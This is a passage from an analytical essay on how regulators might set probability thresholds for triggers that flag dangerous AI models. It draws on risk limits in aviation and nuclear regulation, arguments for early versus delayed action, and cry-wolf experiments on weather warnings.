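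Some of the model's inputs are weak. It takes a measure of how individuals treat gambles over their own income and applies it to the survival of humanity, which Growiec and Prettner call uncharted territory. They also point out that a few company heads or politicians may make the real decision, and they may be unusually willing to take risks. The model also leaves out accidents and misuse, so it understates the danger.

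AI leaders' own choices are hard to interpret as evidence of how they weigh misses against false alarms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. His company kept building AI, which taken at face value implies a loss ratio of at most 9 if the chance is 10%, or at most 3 if it is 25%. But he may believe that his company stopping would remove only a small part of the danger. If it removed a twentieth, the limits would be 180 and 60. His estimate also covers the whole future of AI, whereas each decision concerns the next model.

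### Risk limits in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous industries often write down how much risk they accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect examples:

- In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours.
- British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, as many industries do, they require operators to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.
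- For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

These numbers look more scientific than they are. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from another industry or country, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators are an exception. They worked out from aviation how much benefit, measured by company revenue, an activity must bring to justify one expected death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not capture benefits such as scientific advances.

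A limit on harm also has to be converted before it can serve as a trigger. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability and no safeguards has a 10% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. To keep the yearly risk below 1 in a million, the regulator must act whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above 1 in 100,000, which implies a loss ratio of about 100,000. With a separation of 2, only an extraordinarily low test score could bring the probability that low, so the trigger would fire for practically every model. Even with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, which British regulators of dangerous cargo consider unacceptably high for such a disaster, the trigger would fire for 91% of harmless models.

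Koessler and colleagues recommend a looser approach for a related reason. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to support a firm limit, and that such a limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They want companies to define acceptable risk first, use that definition to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Stating the limit beforehand at least makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. They think regulators should eventually set the limits, because regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk society will accept.

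The closest AI equivalent is the monthly cap on the risk of catastrophe in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, about 1.6% for each company. A cap of 1% a month, to take a round number, does not imply a loss ratio of 99. The cut-off in the formula is the probability that a model is dangerous, judged once, whereas a monthly cap limits how fast risk may accumulate, so the total depends on how long the risk lasts. At 1% a month, the risk reaches 11% in a year and 26% in 30 months. The yearly figure is more than 1,000 times the risk to one person that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable, and a catastrophe would affect everyone.

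If pausing for a month simply removed that month's risk, someone who accepted up to a 1% risk per month would be treating a catastrophe as equal to 100 months of delay, or about eight years. Hardly anyone believes the two are equally bad, so a cap this high makes sense only if a pause mostly postpones the risk, or if a stricter cap would be impossible to enforce or meet.

### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

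People who want early action stress that some harms are permanent and some safeguards take a long time to put in place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Such an agreement would take years to negotiate, so if governments waited for proof, they would probably not have one when they needed it. This argument assumes that a miss would be very harmful and that the response would be slow, but it requires only a modest base rate of danger.

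Its claim of broad consensus is weaker. It cites a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It also cites a survey in which 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, which means most did not. People can agree that a danger deserves attention and still disagree by a factor of ten about how likely it is.

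Adam Thierer argues for waiting in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He thinks the law should treat new technology as innocent until proven guilty, an approach he calls permissionless innovation. His main argument is that the harm from false alarms is easy to overlook, because when a regulator blocks a harmless product, nobody sees the inventions that would have followed. Like Gans, he warns that keeping a product out of use prevents people from learning from it. He adds that regulators who restrict products in advance can still miss harms that nobody foresaw. He would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection after something goes wrong.

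He adds that rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, citing a 2017 finding by the consultancy Deloitte that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. If a restriction that should last one year lasts ten, a false alarm does about ten times the harm. In the running example, that lowers the loss ratio from 50 to 5, and the best trigger then flags 10% of harmless models instead of 44%. An expiry date on the restriction would answer this objection without changing the threshold.

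Thierer accepts the strictest precautions where the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He gives autonomous weapons as an example and would also limit nuclear and chemical technology. Karnofsky's weapons trigger seems to fall within this exception, so the two may disagree more about the evidence than the principle. Thierer justifies precaution for autonomous weapons by saying that the consequences of unrestricted use are "abundantly clear", which nobody can say of an untested general-purpose model.

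The International AI Safety Report's "evidence dilemma" is about whether better evidence will arrive before the response has to begin, whatever the base rate or loss ratio. Casper and colleagues, who warned that calls for evidence can serve to delay regulation, dispute how high the probability cut-off should be. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the base rate, especially whether any figure for extinction is reliable enough to justify a restriction. A new evaluation could shift the argument over timing, but it would do little to settle how much harm a delay does or how bad a catastrophe would be.

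### How people set thresholds

People move their thresholds in the right direction when the odds or the consequences of errors change, but not far enough. David Green and John Swets described this pattern in their 1966 textbook on signal detection, and experiments on weather warnings show something similar.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play the manager of a road-maintenance company. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $6,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. A needless salting therefore wasted $1,000, and a missed freeze lost $5,000 more than salting would have. With that loss ratio of 5, the best rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

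LeClerc asked students about their strategy. Of the 155 who saw the probability of freezing, 34 reported a probability threshold, which averaged about 31% for those shown percentages and 27% for those shown frequencies. Those thresholds would make sense if a missed freeze were between two and three times as bad as a needless salting, but it was five times as bad. Only two of the 155 mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. LeClerc suggests that students risked not salting because salting felt like a certain loss and they rarely saw a freeze. He warns that the reported strategies are only a rough guide to what people did.

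Such caution about extreme thresholds does little harm when the stakes are moderate. In the running example, the neutral threshold is 1 and the best is 0.14. A regulator who moves only halfway, to 0.57, loses 0.64 units per model instead of 0.56. But if the loss ratio is 500, the best threshold is −1.01, and a regulator who moves halfway loses 1.58 units instead of 0.82, which is worse than firing the trigger for every model. Instinct is least reliable for the dangers that triggers are mainly meant to catch, so a regulator should calculate the threshold before seeing any scores.

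### Whether people ignore an alarm after false ones

People who have heard many false alarms may ignore the next one. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where the evacuation alarm sounded falsely so often that people stopped leaving. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody had followed.

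Other field evidence is mixed. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that people become less likely to act on warnings when a high share are false alarms. But LeClerc cites a hurricane study in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again.

LeClerc measured the effect in a controlled experiment by rerunning the road-salting game with a computer aid that advised students when to salt. The penalty was now $5,000, so it was best to salt when the chance of freezing was above 20%. He varied the chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting, and tested 354 students over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. The table averages results for students who saw only the advice and those who also saw the chance of freezing.

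| Aid advises salting at | Alarms | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score | Expected loss per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% (the best cut-off) | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

The compliance score compares how often students followed the aid with how often students who had no aid made the same choice, so 1.00 means the advice had no influence. Compliance dropped when the aid fired at 10%, which is the cry wolf effect. It dropped further at 40%, perhaps because the aid missed so many freezes. Compliance was almost the same at 20% and 30%, even though the aid gave 11 fewer false alarms at 30%.

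LeClerc and Joslyn reached the same conclusion in the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). Very high and very low numbers of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the number had no significant effect. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that they judged the cry wolf effect to be moderate.

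Students' trust in an aid was a poor guide to its quality. They trusted the 40% aid most, although it missed 11 of the 18 freezes and anyone who followed it would have lost more than by salting every night. A regulator who chose the trigger most trusted by the people subject to it could likewise miss most of the danger.

Part of the reason may be that people notice the share of alarms that are false, which falls slowly as the cut-off rises. Raising the aid's cut-off from 10% to 40% reduced the false-alarm rate on harmless nights from 90% to 19%, but the share of alarms that were false fell only from 68% to 53%.

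### What lost compliance adds to the cost of a false alarm

A trigger that people often ignore doesn't need to fire less, because a fixed level of compliance doesn't affect the best threshold. If only half of companies follow an alarm, a correct alarm prevents half as much harm and a false alarm wastes half as much effort, so the ratio between them stays the same. The threshold has to move only if a false alarm reduces compliance with later alarms.

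A false alarm that lowers compliance does more harm when the trigger prevents more loss. In the running example, never firing loses 5 units per model and the best trigger loses 0.56, so full compliance saves 4.44 units per model. If one false alarm lowers compliance by one percentage point for the next ten models, it adds a loss of 0.01 × 10 × 4.44, or 0.44 units. The total loss from the false alarm is then 1.44 units instead of 1, and the loss ratio falls from 50 to about 35.

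| Compliance lost after each false alarm | Loss from a false alarm | Effective loss ratio | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50 | 0.14 | 97% | 44% |
| 1 point | 1.4 | 35 | 0.33 | 95% | 37% |
| 5 points | 3.1 | 16 | 0.72 | 90% | 24% |
| 10 points | 5.1 | 10 | 0.96 | 85% | 17% |

LeClerc's results suggest a place near the top of this table. Lowering the aid's threshold from 20% to 10% added nine false alarms and reduced the compliance score by about a tenth, or roughly 1% per false alarm. If AI developers and governments reacted the same way, the cry wolf effect would justify only a slightly higher threshold.

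AI companies may well react differently from the participants, who were students of about 19 playing for a few dollars and who learned every night whether the alarm had been right. An AI trigger fires a few times a year, and often nobody finds out whether it was right. A company also has money at stake each time it complies, so a single costly false alarm could give it a reason to rewrite its policy. That would be a much larger loss of compliance than one point. A missed danger would also damage trust, which is a reason to set the threshold lower.

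The experiments are more useful on how to limit the damage. Among students whose decision aid used the best cut-off, those who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often. They lost $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice. Raising the cut-off to 30% to reduce false alarms, without showing the probability, lowered the loss only to $1,033, which was not a statistically significant change.

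In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) found a similar advantage in a simpler game. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay 25 tokens (75 in some groups) to avoid a possible loss of 100. The chance of the loss varied from round to round and averaged 50%. Some players saw the probability, some a recommendation, some both, and some neither. Recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one players would have made without a forecast. Probabilities worked better at getting players to switch from that choice, because players lost faith in bare recommendations more easily after false alarms. Showing both captured most of the benefit of each.

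An AI trigger usually asks a company not to release a model it would release by default, so an alarm alone is probably less effective than one that gives a probability. Explaining the rule behind the alarm doesn't seem to be enough. LeClerc told some students how the aid calculated its advice and others why following it would lead to better results in the long run, and neither explanation improved their decisions or their trust. Bolton and Katok also found little evidence that an explanation could replace the probability. A regulator that announces "we cannot rule out danger" would do better to add, for example, that it estimates the probability at 5% and acts on anything above 2%.
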